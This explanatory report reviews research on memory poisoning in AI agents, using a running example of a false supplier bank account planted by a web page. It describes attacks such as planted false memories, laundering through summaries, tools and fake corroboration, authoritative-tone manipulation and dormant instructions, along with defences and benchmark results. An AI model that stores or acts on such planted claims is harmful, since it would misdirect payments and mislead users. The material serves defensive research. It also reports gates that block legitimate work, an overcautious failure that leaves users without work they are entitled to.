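| Aegis, all four stages | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa v2, a trained classifier | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |

The study's abstract pairs the 83.2% with the 1.5%, but the two figures come from different versions of the screen. With the language model switched on, the screen catches more attacks but also raises more than twice as many false alarms. This version still compares well with the trained classifier.

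The 62.0% should also be read with caution. The first three stages caught 155 of 250 indirect attacks, all 155 through the detector for secrets, because those attacks happened to contain strings that looked like passwords. The rules for injected commands caught none. These stages would have caught far fewer attacks from someone who wasn't after passwords.

Karunanidhi then tried an attack without commands. LongMemEval is a standard test in which an agent answers questions about long chat histories. For 120 of its questions, a language model made up a wrong answer and wrote three short, ordinary exchanges stating it. In one example, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the planted exchange gives the number as 15. The exchanges reused the question's key words, but nobody refined them by trial and error.

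The screen refused none of the 360 planted memories. They made up about 1.2% of the stored memories, yet accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. The agent retrieved 15 memories for each question, and on average 20% of them were planted, which is consistent with all three falsehoods reaching the agent each time. A planted memory ranked first for every question.

Karunanidhi argues that a better screen of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because recognising a false statement generally takes information from outside the statement. The argument covers screens in general, but Karunanidhi measured only one. It is convincing for the playlists, since nothing about the number 15 looks wrong. It is weaker where a program can compare the claim with information the agent already has. In this test the true answers were in memory too, so a check for contradictions might have flagged the conflict between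 15 and 20. The program would still have needed a way to tell which number was right, since the user could have deleted five playlists.

### Ranking memories by origin

If a false statement gets into memory, the agent may still avoid it by ranking untrusted memories lower. Aegis does this by adding a term for trust to each memory's score:

*score* = *w*ₛ × *similarity* + *w*ₜ × *trust* + smaller terms

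Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. Trust is 0 for untrusted memories and 0.7 for internal ones. If the other terms are equal, an internal memory stays ahead of an untrusted one as long as the untrusted memory's lead in similarity is less than

0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

By default, *w*ₜ is 0.15 and *w*ₛ is 0.60, so the margin is 0.175. The planted memories outscored the genuine evidence by 0.32 because they repeated the wording of the questions. The default setting therefore had no detectable effect. Accuracy was 31.7% with it and 30.0% without it (*p* = 0.80). Karunanidhi admits to picking the weight by intuition, and this calculation would have shown the problem.

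Karunanidhi next raised *w*ₜ to 0.35 and lowered *w*ₛ to 0.45, which widens the margin to 0.544. To find out what the larger weight would do to honest outside content, Karunanidhi also built two more versions of the memory store. All three use the same 120 questions:

| Contents of the memory store | Accuracy without trust ranking | Accuracy with the larger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Planted falsehoods; all other memories are internal | 30.0% | 47.5% |
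| Planted falsehoods, plus harmless outside content | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No falsehoods, but the needed evidence came from outside | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the first store, only the planted memories were untrusted, so the label alone identified the false ones. The middle row shows that the larger weight still helped in the second store, where about 94% of the untrusted memories were harmless. However, none of those harmless memories contained an answer to a question, so ranking untrusted memories lower reduced distractions as well as falsehoods. The 70.0% is therefore a best case.

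In the last row, the defence caused all the damage. An untrusted memory loses 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points, while a perfect similarity match adds only 0.45. The needed evidence didn't reach the model for any of the 120 questions. The agent said it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers, which is easier to notice than a confident error.

Few real systems will get all their evidence from outside. Karunanidhi reasons that the loss should be proportional, so a system that gets 10% of its evidence from untrusted channels would lose about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The larger weight also kept out planted memories less completely than it kept out honest evidence. In the first store, planted text still filled 8.8% of the retrieved context, probably because the attack copied the wording of the questions, which someone writing an honest web page has no reason to do.

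An origin label does not measure whether a memory is true or useful. The stranger's claim about Norvale and Norvale's own announcement would both be correctly labeled "outside content", and ranking by that label would put both near the bottom. An investigator should also not treat the label as a finding that a record is false.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved memories may come from outside, instead of subtracting points, but hasn't built such a limit. Its size would matter, because a limit of three in 15 would have let in all three planted memories for each question.

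### When trust depends on wording

Some systems use a claim's wording to help set their confidence in it. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) built Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as 90% for Norvale's old account and 10% for a new one. A language model rates each new statement's reliability from 0 to 1 by its phrasing. "Maybe" and "I think" lower the rating, and "confirmed" raises it.

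This works well when confident people are usually right. In Singh's test on invented statements that followed this pattern, Nous always identified the current value, while a memory that kept only the latest statement scored 67%. When Singh made the false statements sound confident and the true ones hesitant, Nous failed every time.

An attacker can reverse the pattern on purpose. Singh wrote false claims in an authoritative tone, and the software rated them 0.96 on average, compared with 0.25 for hedged phrasing. Singh also wrote the rating software, so the result doesn't show that any product in use would fail. But whoever writes a text can choose its tone, so tone can't be the basis for trusting it.

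Singh's remedy is to let the channel set a ceiling:

*reliability* = min(*trust in the channel*, *rating of the wording*)

If the company gives web pages a trust score of 0.2, a claim from the web gets a score of at most 0.2, however confidently it is worded. In a simulation, Singh set four trusted statements against as many as 50 false ones from a channel with that score, and the memory never adopted the false value. A memory that used majority vote kept the true value against three false statements but always switched to the false one against ten.

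In Nous, repetition doesn't help an attacker whose statements are given low reliability. If a fact has only two possible values, a statement with reliability *r* multiplies the odds of the value it asserts by *r*/(1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.2 that factor is 0.25, so each repetition of the false account number makes the agent believe it less. At 0.5 a statement has no effect, and above 0.5 enough repetitions will convince the agent. Consistent with this, Singh found that the defence worked at channel trust levels up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

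This is harsher than ignoring an untrusted source, because the software counts the source's claim as evidence for the opposite. If Norvale had changed banks and said so on its website, the announcement would have strengthened the agent's belief in the old account. Singh also found that accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average when true corrections came through a channel with a trust of 0.3.

The ceiling also fails if the label is wrong. When Singh routed the false claims through a trusted tool that had taken in outside data, the attack succeeded every time. The same would happen with a supplier database that copies from the web. The attack failed again once the tool's output was given the same low trust as its original source. Singh set these labels within the simulation and didn't build software to track them through real tools, which is harder, especially when an agent rewrites its own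 notes.

### Larger and smaller tests of write-time checks

Some tools that screen memories as they are written have scored much better, though the scores depend on what the tests contained. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a free OWASP tool that checks everything an agent writes to its memory or reads from it. On a benchmark of 55 cases, the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5%) and flagged none of the 15 harmless samples. Each check takes a median of 59 microseconds.

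Fifteen harmless samples are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A screen that wrongly flags 18% of harmless text would still make no errors on 15 random samples about one time in 20. The tool's developers also picked the attacks by hand, from four categories: injected commands, changes to protected entries, leaked secrets and entries of unusual size. None of these categories includes plain false statements. Two of the three misses were access tokens slightly longer than the pattern the tool matches, and the third was a large entry just under the size limit. Vaishnavi Gudur, who leads the project, calls the current rules a first layer.

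The protection for fixed entries could still help with the supplier. If the company kept Norvale's account number in a protected entry, the tool would detect any change to it, however innocent the wording. Someone would have to approve legitimate changes, since the tool would detect those too. But the protection wouldn't cover a new free-text note with a different number, which is what the purchasing agent saved.

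Dash and colleagues built a much larger test set, MPBench, with 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. It covers four ways outside text can become a memory. A page may contain an explicit instruction to remember something. The agent may save a claim that seems useful, such as the supplier note, because it has been instructed to keep useful facts. It may also pick up the text while summarising a long session or turning a finished task into a reusable procedure.

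Dash and colleagues ran the attacks on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same language model in both. When the attack was a false fact presented as useful knowledge, OpenClaw stored it in 8.3% of cases and Hermes in 64.5%. They attribute the gap mainly to Hermes's looser rules about what to save. A company could therefore keep out many false facts by having its agent save less, though Dash and colleagues don't report how many useful facts OpenClaw failed to save.

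They also tried four existing detectors of prompt injection. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model and flagged 67.7% of the attacks and 1.0% of the harmless examples. It caught 84.4% of attacks with an obvious signal, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those without one. The weakest, DataFilter, flagged 23.0% of attacks and 53.3% of harmless examples. Adapting the detectors to memory attacks changed little overall. PIGuard's detection rate rose from 38.3% to 47.7%, but it raised more false alarms, and PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 61.6%. The main gain was in CommandSans, which went from flagging 45.0% of harmless examples to 8.7%.

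The 42.5% catch rate on MPBench's subtle attacks and Aegis's zero out of 360 come from different kinds of attack. MPBench's subtle cases include risky advice, such as entering a password at an unfamiliar address, which a judge can find suspicious without knowing the facts. The judge has no such clue when someone misstates the number of playlists.

### Checking a claim against existing memories

A screen can do better if it has more to go on than the new text. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested a check that compares each new memory with trusted ones already in the store. It computes a risk from 0 to 1:

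*risk* = min(1, 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*)

Here *a* is the overlap in wording with an existing memory, *s* indicates a conflict in a specific detail such as an email address, and *u* indicates words that signal a change, such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the new memory if the risk exceeds 0.58.

Suppose the purchasing agent already has a trusted note with Norvale's old account, and the new claim's overlap with that note is 0.6. If the software counts an account number as a specific detail and "changed" as language of change, the risk is 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82, and the check rejects the claim. If it doesn't recognise account numbers, the risk is 0.47 and the check accepts the claim. In either case, a true announcement in the same words would have the same score. If Norvale were a new supplier, the check would have no earlier note to compare with the claim.

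Gao and colleagues ran 1,227 attacks on ten language models and counted how often the agent later behaved as the attacker intended. Some attacks used a single false memory, some split the falsehood among several memories that each looked harmless, and some planted a memory that mattered only in a particular later situation.

| Defence | All attacks | Single false memory | Split among several | Dormant until a later situation |
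|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Ranking by source | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Comparison with existing memories | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model as judge | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Ranking, comparison and a check for unusual content | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Ranking by source multiplied each memory's relevance score by a weight, for example 0.7 for user input and 0.4 for a tool's output. It did little against single false memories, probably because the agent retrieved three memories at a time and a false memory that closely matched the query still ranked in the top three after its score was lowered. It worked much better against split attacks, which usually need the agent to retrieve several pieces together.

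The comparison with existing memories and the language-model judge were far more effective. Both had information about existing memories that Aegis's screen lacked; the judge received it as a summary. Even so, they let through more of the split and dormant attacks, whose parts may not contradict anything in memory when they are written.

The comparison check reduced accuracy on tasks without an attack only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.7%. But Gao and colleagues wrote the harmless memories for those tasks straight into the store, so that the check would have something to compare later claims with. The 93.7% is therefore little help in estimating how often the check would refuse a legitimate update, such as a supplier's real change of bank.

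A separate experiment shows how much that omission could hide. Gao and colleagues refused every new memory, true or false, and then asked questions that depended on a legitimate update. The agents behaved as the attacker intended only 3.7% of the time, lower than the overall rate for any defence in the table, but they answered only 2.2% of the questions correctly.

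## Keeping the origin attached when the agent rewrites a memory

The purchasing agent's valid signature on the supplier note hides that the note's content came from a web page. Security researchers call this laundering, in which content loses its link to an untrusted origin when an agent rewrites it, a tool repeats it, or other content appears to confirm it. The 15 March summary launders the note's claim again.

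To prevent this, a company has to carry the origin of each old memory over to any new memory made from it. Ouyang and Hou do this in MemLineage with a graph that records each memory's parents.

### How an untrusted label passes from parent to child

In the graph, each memory is a point. An arrow runs from an older memory to a newer one if the older one was in the model's prompt when the agent wrote the newer one. For the false account number, the arrows look like this:

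```
web page (mem-0416)  →  supplier note (mem-0417)  →  summary of 15 March
```

By default, the software keeps track of which memories it last retrieved and lists them as the parents of whatever the agent writes next, so the agent doesn't have to declare them itself.

Each arrow has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which estimates how much the parent contributed to the new text. The company chooses a threshold *τ*, and the software ignores arrows with a weight of *τ* or less. The new memory then takes the least trusted level among the parents that remain:

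*level*(new) = max { *level*(*p*) : *p* is a parent with *w*(*p*, new) > *τ* }

A higher level means less trust, and the rule takes the maximum of the parents' levels, not the average. The web page has level 3, so if its arrow counts, the supplier note gets level 3 too. The summary then also gets level 3, even if the other twenty-nine of its thirty parents have level 0.

Ouyang and Hou prove that, under this rule, a memory is untrusted if a chain of arrows leads to it from an earlier untrusted memory and every weight in the chain exceeds the threshold. This holds for chains of any length because the untrusted parent is among those that count at each step, so the maximum can't fall back to a trusted level. The theorem doesn't cover chains with a weight at or below the threshold.

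The label matters when the agent tries to act. On 24 March the software retrieves the summary, checks its signature, and places it in the prompt between markers that show its level. If the model then proposes a payment, a gate finds the marked memories that mention the payment's details and reads their levels, without asking the model which memories it used. Since the summary has level 3 and a payment is a sensitive action, the gate can refuse, ask an employee, or remove the untrusted memories and have the agent try again. The agent may still use the summary to answer a harmless question about Norvale.

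The gate can also repair the payment. The company lists which kinds of source may supply each detail. For example, only the supplier database may supply an account number. If the database still holds Norvale's old account, the gate puts that number into the payment and records both the source it rejected and the source it used. This would have saved the money in the supplier case, but if Norvale really had changed banks, it would have sent the money to the wrong account.

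### Estimating how much a parent contributed

Ouyang and Hou describe three ways to set the weights:

| Method | Weight of each parent | What it needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 1 for every memory in the prompt | A list of what the prompt contained | Used in the main tests |
| Ask a second model | That model's score from 0 to 1 | One more model call per write | Tested with invented scores, not with a real model |
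| Measure attention | The attention the model paid to the parent while writing | Access to the model's internal values | No results yet |

Treating everything in the agent's prompt as a parent of the new memory includes every parent that was there, but it marks too many memories as untrusted. If a web page about shipping rates was in the prompt when the agent noted an employee's holiday dates, the dates would become untrusted.

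A second model can remove such labels by judging that the page contributed nothing. But to do so it has to read the attacker's text, which may contain instructions to give a low score. Ouyang and Hou pass each memory to the judge as quoted data, tell the judge not to follow instructions in it, and limit each memory to 2,000 bytes and each request to 20 memories. They acknowledge that some risk remains. With the limit of 20, the judge would never read ten of the 15 March summary's parents, and a company would have to decide what weight to give them.

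Measuring attention removes the need for the judge, but most companies rent their models through an interface that doesn't reveal attention. Ouyang and Hou call measuring attention the strongest of their methods, but this is a prediction because they report no results.

### Five rewritings and a threshold

A judge might become less certain of a parent's influence each time the agent rewrites a claim. To see what would happen, Ouyang and Hou replaced the judge with a script that starts at 0.9 and multiplies the weight by 0.7 at each further step. After *K* rewritings, the last arrow in the chain has the weight

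*w* = 0.9 × 0.7^(*K*−1)

The untrusted label survives only if this weight is above the threshold:

| Rewritings | Weight of the last arrow | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 2 | 0.63 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 3 | 0.44 | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| 4 | 0.31 | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| 5 | 0.22 | Survives | Lost | Lost |

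A higher threshold is therefore less safe, because the software ignores more parents. A company that tested only one rewrite would find that a threshold of 0.50 works, but it would lose the label at the third rewrite.

Ouyang and Hou conclude that a system allowing five rewritings needs a threshold of at most 0.10. Under the formula, however, any threshold below the fifth weight, which is 0.216 before rounding, would work. They arrived at 0.10 because they tried only seven thresholds, and the next one up, 0.30, fails. For three rewritings they likewise recommend at most 0.30, although anything below 0.441 would work.

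The starting value and the rate of decline are assumptions. A real judge compares each new note with its immediate parent, so a close paraphrase of a paraphrase might score as high as the first paraphrase. These numbers aren't enough to set a threshold, which requires measuring how a real judge scores real rewritings.

### Losing a parent

If no parent exceeds the threshold, the software labels the new memory trusted. Ouyang and Hou chose this default so that the software wouldn't label a memory untrusted without evidence. As a result, a broken link moves a memory from the worst trust level to the best.

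They tried three attacks that exploit this. In the first, the agent wrote a note without naming its parent and without having just retrieved anything, so the graph had no arrow between the two. In the second, the untrusted parent received a weight of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.30, while trusted parents kept high weights. The third used the five rewritings described above. With the default settings, all three attacks led to the sensitive action.

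Stricter settings stopped all three. They make the software refuse sensitive actions based on a memory without parents, count every parent with a weight above zero, and lower the threshold for repeated summaries. Only the refusal disrupted any of the four harmless tasks that Ouyang and Hou checked. It blocked an e-mail that a user had asked the agent to remember, because a memory that comes straight from the user has no parents.

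Ouyang and Hou's handling of an unreachable judge seems to have the same weakness. When the connection fails, their software assigns a low weight, which they describe as the safe response. But under the default rule, a low weight removes the untrusted label unless the threshold is even lower, so a network fault could cause the supplier note to lose its label.

When a weight is too low, the gate does not count the link to the web page, but an investigator can still follow it because the signed record lists the page as a parent. If the agent leaves the parent out, the investigator has no link to follow. A company should therefore record every memory and document that was in the prompt, even if its gate uses only some of them.

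### How well MemLineage performed

Ouyang and Hou first ran three scripted attacks. One planted a memory under an unregistered key, one stored a false experience under the agent's own key, and one had the agent summarise outside text and then act on the summary. All three worked against an agent without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only the first attack, while MemLineage stopped all three. In this test the software counted every parent, and each attack had only one possible outcome. The results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often it would fail against real attackers.

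They then attached the gate to AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools, and ran six banking cases with GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model. The attacker's transfer went through in all six cases without a defence, in all six with signatures alone, and in none with MemLineage.

This result has three limitations. Ouyang and Hou configured the agent to treat records in tool output as trusted instructions. With ordinary settings and a plainer attack, the same undefended model made the attacker's transfer in only one of six cases. Six cases are also very few, since a defence that let through 39% of attacks would still stop six in a row about one time in twenty. AgentDojo also has no memory that lasts between sessions, and Ouyang and Hou supplied the trusted account details from the benchmark's own answers. The test therefore examined the gate and did not check whether a label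 survives rewriting.

In another experiment, closer to the supplier case, an agent summarised an outside supplier's document in one session and retrieved only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model took it. A third model, GPT-5.2, never attempted the action, so its results provide no evidence about the defence.

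The gate's precision affects how much everyday work the agent can finish. In 13 scripted tasks whose prompts mixed trusted and untrusted text, the agent completed none with a cruder gate that refused whenever anything untrusted was present. It completed nine when the gate checked each detail of the action separately and repaired it where possible, and this gate still kept out all 13 of the attacker's values.

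### Fixing a memory's authority when the agent writes it

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, rejects the idea of judging a memory by its links. An attacker may be able to change those links along with the wording. Louck calls a defence malleable if someone can raise a memory's authority by transforming it, without approval from any trusted source. An agent's memory offers three ways to do so:

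- The agent summarises the false claim, as it did on 3 March.
- A trusted tool repeats it. For example, the agent sends the account number to a supplier database for formatting, and the database sends it back.
- Several planted items agree. The attacker could put the same account number on three websites.

In Louck's TMA-NM design, the software uses a memory's origin to decide, when the memory is written, what it may be used for. Outside content can't support any consequential action. The agent's own notes may inform an answer, and the user's words and the output of trusted tools may support an action. Later rewriting never loosens these limits, so a note derived from outside content stays as restricted as its source.

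The software also marks a tool's output as untrusted if any memory or value that goes into the call is untrusted. It doesn't need to know what happens inside the tool. In the database example, the returned account number would remain untrusted because the agent had taken it from the supplier note.

Outside information is sometimes right, so the design includes two ways to release it. The payment to Norvale could go ahead if two independent trusted sources, such as the company's register and a confirmation from the bank, gave the same account number. Otherwise a user has to approve it. The approval covers a specific tool, account, amount and time, and it works only once. If somebody changes the account number afterwards, the approval is void.

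Two sources count as independent if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no common source of data. Louck tested what happens when an attacker controls some of them, using three models:

| Sources the attacker controls | Sources required | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 0% |
| Two independent ones | Two | 67% |
| Two under the same administration, if the software only counts sources | Two | 67% |
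| Two under the same administration, if the software checks who runs them | Two | 0% |
| Two independent ones | Three | 0% |

Louck recommends two sources for routine, reversible actions and at least three for large payments, but has no data on how often a company would have even two sources for a supplier's new bank account. Without enough sources, a person has to approve the payment.

### Three theorems about a small model

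Louck wrote the design down in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing systems, and used a program that checks every state such a system can reach. The property to check was that no untrusted memory ever leads to a consequential action unless two independent trusted sources support it or a user has approved that action. The model had three places for memories, at most two sessions, and a requirement of two sources. Louck states three results for it:

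1. A gate that decides by a memory's content, or by a link that someone could derive from the content, isn't safe. The program found a short counterexample, in which the agent writes an untrusted memory, paraphrases it and acts.
2. If the software doesn't fix the origin at the time of writing, the property fails.
3. If the software fixes the origin and releases memories only in the two permitted ways, the property holds in all 3,270 states that the model can reach.

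To extend the last result to longer histories, Louck used an inductive invariant, a condition that remains true after any single step if it was true before it. The program confirmed this for the small model. Louck argues that more memories or sessions would make no difference, but does not prove this mechanically.

The theorems have limited application to real agents because, in the model, paraphrasing changes the text and links of an existing memory but leaves its origin alone. A real agent writes a new note, and the software has to work out which origin to give it. If the software has no record that the web page was in the prompt, it will label the note "agent". TMA-NM therefore needs much the same list of inputs that MemLineage keeps in its graph.

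The first theorem also doesn't clearly apply to every kind of link. An attacker can influence a second model's score because the score depends on the text that model reads. The method that counts everything uses a list that ordinary code compiles from the prompt, so the wording of a web page can't remove the page from that list.

### The laundering benchmark

Louck compared five kinds of defence on eight language models from six developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each defence, Louck ran 192 trials of a direct attack and 192 of each of the three kinds of laundering. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models might attempt the attacker's action more or less often, but TMA-NM's gate is ordinary code outside the model and would apply the same rule.

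| Defence | Direct attack succeeded | Laundering succeeded | Well-supported legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Access rules that assume memory is clean | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 47% for lineage averages very different results. Without a defence, attacks through a summary succeeded in 74% of trials, attacks through a trusted tool in 68%, and attacks through false agreement in 61%. Louck reports that lineage failed against summaries and tools but resisted false agreement. The average of 74, 68 and 0 is 47, so lineage apparently blocked every attack through false agreement but did nothing to reduce the success of the other two kinds.

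A stricter rule for missing links solves half of this. In a separate test on three models, Louck compared a lineage gate that allows an action when it can't trace the memory's parents with one that refuses it:

| Rule when the parents are unclear | Attacks through a summary | Attacks through a trusted tool | Legitimate actions with unclear parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 78% succeeded | 74% succeeded | 100% allowed |
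| Refuse | 0% succeeded | 74% succeeded | 0% allowed |
| TMA-NM | 0% succeeded | 0% succeeded | 100% allowed |

Refusing memories without a clear origin doesn't help when a trusted tool repeats the claim, because the memory is then clearly linked to a source that the gate accepts.

Louck also checked whether the defence that scores content had used a bad setting. A language model rated each memory from 0 to 100 for malice, and the software blocked memories above a chosen score. The strictest setting blocked every attack and every legitimate action. With the threshold at 5, the system allowed a third of the legitimate actions, and 3.7% of attacks succeeded. The lowest threshold that allowed all legitimate actions was 75, which let 25.9% of attacks through. The percentages are rough because the test had only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate cases, but no setting came close to stopping all the attacks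 while allowing all the legitimate actions. This agrees with the earlier finding that a content screen accepted all 360 plain false statements.

Louck removed the parts of TMA-NM one at a time to test what each one contributed. Without the fixed origin, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without release by two trusted sources, no attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the tamper-evident log of decisions changed neither figure, because the log is written after each decision and can't alter it. An experiment that counts attacks therefore can't measure the log's usefulness. The investigator in April would find it useful because it shows whether the gate allowed the payment because two sources vouched for it or because one employee did.

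Louck also tested TMA-NM with Mem0, a widely used memory system that has a language model condense and merge what it stores. Louck kept the origin labels in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't change. The attacks succeeded in half of the 96 trials without a defence and in none of the 96 with TMA-NM. Both setups carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

### Why the results for lineage differ

MemLineage stopped the summary attack in Ouyang and Hou's test, but lineage failed against summaries in Louck's. The results are compatible because the tests make different assumptions about whether a summary stays linked to its source. Ouyang and Hou's software automatically recorded the outside document as a parent, so the link survived the summary. In Louck's benchmark, laundering breaks the link, and the lineage gate then treats the memory as trusted, as MemLineage does by default when it finds no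 strong parent. The benchmark shows what happens after a lineage system has lost a link, but it can't measure how often MemLineage would lose one.

Louck designed TMA-NM, wrote the benchmark, and programmed the lineage gate from a description of the method instead of running MemLineage. In one supporting experiment, that gate clearly behaved differently from MemLineage's. It let through 24.4% of undisguised attacks because it allowed correctly labelled outside content to trigger actions, which Ouyang and Hou's gate is designed to prevent. Louck also writes that MemLineage gives legitimate outside information no way to support an action, but MemLineage's gate can ask the user. Like Louck, Ouyang and Hou tested their own system. They did not try an attack in which a trusted tool repeats the claim, so they have no result to compare with Louck's 74% for that route.

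The designs are more alike than a reader would expect from the 47% and 0% figures. Louck accepts that a lineage system would stop these attacks if it carried origins in a form nobody could alter, and counts such a system as a version of TMA-NM. If a company ran MemLineage with every parent counted and refused to act on memories without parents, it would have much of what Louck recommends. Louck's strongest addition is the rule that untrusted input makes a tool's output untrusted.

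All of Louck's guarantees depend on the software assigning the right origin. Louck presents the two-source requirement as a limit on the damage from one compromised source. This works when the false number sits in an untrusted memory and the compromised source only confirms it. But the gate requires support only when an untrusted memory supplies the value. In the earlier example, the supplier database has copied the false number from the web. The agent queries it for Norvale's account, and the query contains nothing untrusted. The database returns 4471 under the label "trusted tool", and the published rule then allows the payment on that single source.

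### Trusting only what the user typed or confirmed

In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reduce the dependence on correct labels but don't remove it. They too assume that the software labels content by its source, but they trust only the words the user types and the values someone confirms. Everything else is untrusted, including pasted text, error messages and the output of the company's own database. The software therefore only has to distinguish typing from everything else, rather than identify which tools deserve trust.

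That would have caught the copied account number. It might not catch the prompts that Microsoft found behind links, because the software might count them as typed by the user.

PerMIT also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans and acts. When the agent looks up Norvale, this model receives only a reference such as *h*₃, which it can pass to a tool without seeing the text behind it. A separate model, which has no access to tools, searches the untrusted memories, and any summary it writes is also untrusted. On 24 March the agent would propose paying the account behind *h*₃. The software would then show an employee the account number, the payment tool it was meant for, and its source, a tool's output. If the employee accepted, the software would save a new, trusted copy of the number and leave the original untrusted.

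Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this arrangement. The first is that a sensitive tool receives only values that the user typed or approved for that tool. The second concerns two runs of the agent that have the same typed input and random choices and differ only in their untrusted content. If the software displays exactly the same things and receives the same decisions in both runs, the agent behaves the same way. Hidden text can therefore influence the agent only through what appears on the confirmation screens.

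Jiang and colleagues checked both proofs for a single user in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proofs hold for histories of any length, which makes them stronger than an exhaustive check of three memories and two sessions. But they apply to a formal description, and a company's actual software could differ from it. So far the team provides the Lean files only on request.

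TMA-NM is stricter than PerMIT about what an approval permits. In PerMIT, when an employee approves the account ending 4471 for the payment tool, the approval also covers later payments. It isn't tied to a supplier, an amount or a date, so the agent could use the account for another supplier's invoice without asking again. Jiang and colleagues chose this design to spare users repeated questions, and they acknowledge that separately approved values could combine into a payment nobody reviewed.

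Trojan Hippo, the benchmark used to test PerMIT, plants an instruction that lies dormant until a later session. Without a defence, between 0% and 80% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the type of memory. With PerMIT and a gate that approved every request, the rate was between 0% and 10% across four models. When a language model decided which requests to approve, no attack succeeded. The agents became less useful when that model was small and refused legitimate requests. Agents running on Kimi-K2.5 averaged 91 across seven kinds of useful task when the gate always decided correctly, and 71 when one of the small models made the decisions.

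PerMIT can also pool approvals, so that once enough users have accepted a memory, later users needn't check it. Like other forms of corroboration, this is weaker if the people or models who approve tend to make the same mistakes. In a live test that required ten approvals, none of 12 planted instructions became generally trusted. In simulations, the risk rose as the reviewers' errors became more alike, so Jiang and colleagues recommend reviewers who use different models.

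They haven't measured how well people decide at the gate, or tried attacks that adapt to a particular reviewer. The Norvale payment would be a hard case because the screen would show an ordinary account number from an untrusted source, and a busy employee who expects suppliers to change banks now and then might accept it. In that case the money would still go to the stranger, but the investigator would find a record of the exact number and source shown on the screen, and of the decision to accept.

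## What the audit log should contain

A signed memory record describes one stored note. To find out how that note led to a payment, an investigator also needs a log of the searches, prompts, approvals and transfers that followed. Log entries take up storage and may contain private data, so a company has to choose what to include. It can start from Norvale's complaint in April and work out what the investigator will want to know.

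### Seven events and the questions they answer

| Event | What to record | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The text, its writer, a saved copy of the source, the parent memories, the time | Who stored this, and what was it based on? |
| Classification | The origin label, any judgement of the content with its confidence, the classifier's version | Why did the memory get this label? |
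| Change | The old and new values, who made the change and why | Was the memory the same on the day of the payment? |
| Retrieval | The query, and the memories found, with their versions, order and scores | Did this memory reach the agent, and what did it outrank? |
| Decision | The exact prompt, the model's version and output, the policy verdict, any human approval | What did the model read, and who or what allowed the action? |
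| Action | The tool, its exact inputs, the result, an outside reference number | What happened outside the conversation? |
| Deletion | The memory's identifier, who or what removed it, when and why | Did the memory never exist, or did somebody remove it? |

Developers can easily leave out several of these fields because an agent works without them. Many would keep only a memory's current label, which can mislead an investigator. In one of *MutMem*'s tests, each of 100 simulated attacks planted five similar passages. The detector had nothing to compare the first passage with, so it left that passage "unverified". After the others arrived, the system relabelled the first one as likely poison. If an agent had used the passage before the relabelling, an investigator who saw only the final label would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored a warning.

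*MutMem* keeps every label a memory has had. Each classification entry holds the label, a confidence score from 0 to 1,000, a hash of the memory's text and a hash of the previous classification. A corresponding signed event records the classifier's version and the signals it found. If a classifier turns out to be faulty, the company can use its version number to list every memory it labelled. The confidence score helps separate borderline cases from clear ones, though it is only the classifier's own estimate.

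For retrievals, it helps to log the candidates that the agent didn't receive. Saidi also ran the 100 attacks with the labels switched on and off. Planted passages were among the candidates for all 100 questions, with or without the labels. They reached the top five for 94 questions without the labels and for none with them. A log of only the top five would look the same whether the labels had kept the passages out or nobody had planted any. In the supplier case, the candidates would show whether the agent's memory also held Norvale's old account number, and how far behind it ranked.

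Software may change retrieved memories before they reach the model by shortening them, adding a warning or dropping the last few to save space, so the log should contain the exact prompt. It should also contain the output, because the same prompt can lead to different answers. Two of the configurations that Saidi compared sent the model identical prompts for every question, which he could confirm from the recorded hashes. Yet with planted passages in the store, a second model judged 65 of 100 answers correct in one configuration and 71 in the other. Either the answers or the judgements must have varied, and an investigator can't count on regenerating an output from a saved prompt and a model version.

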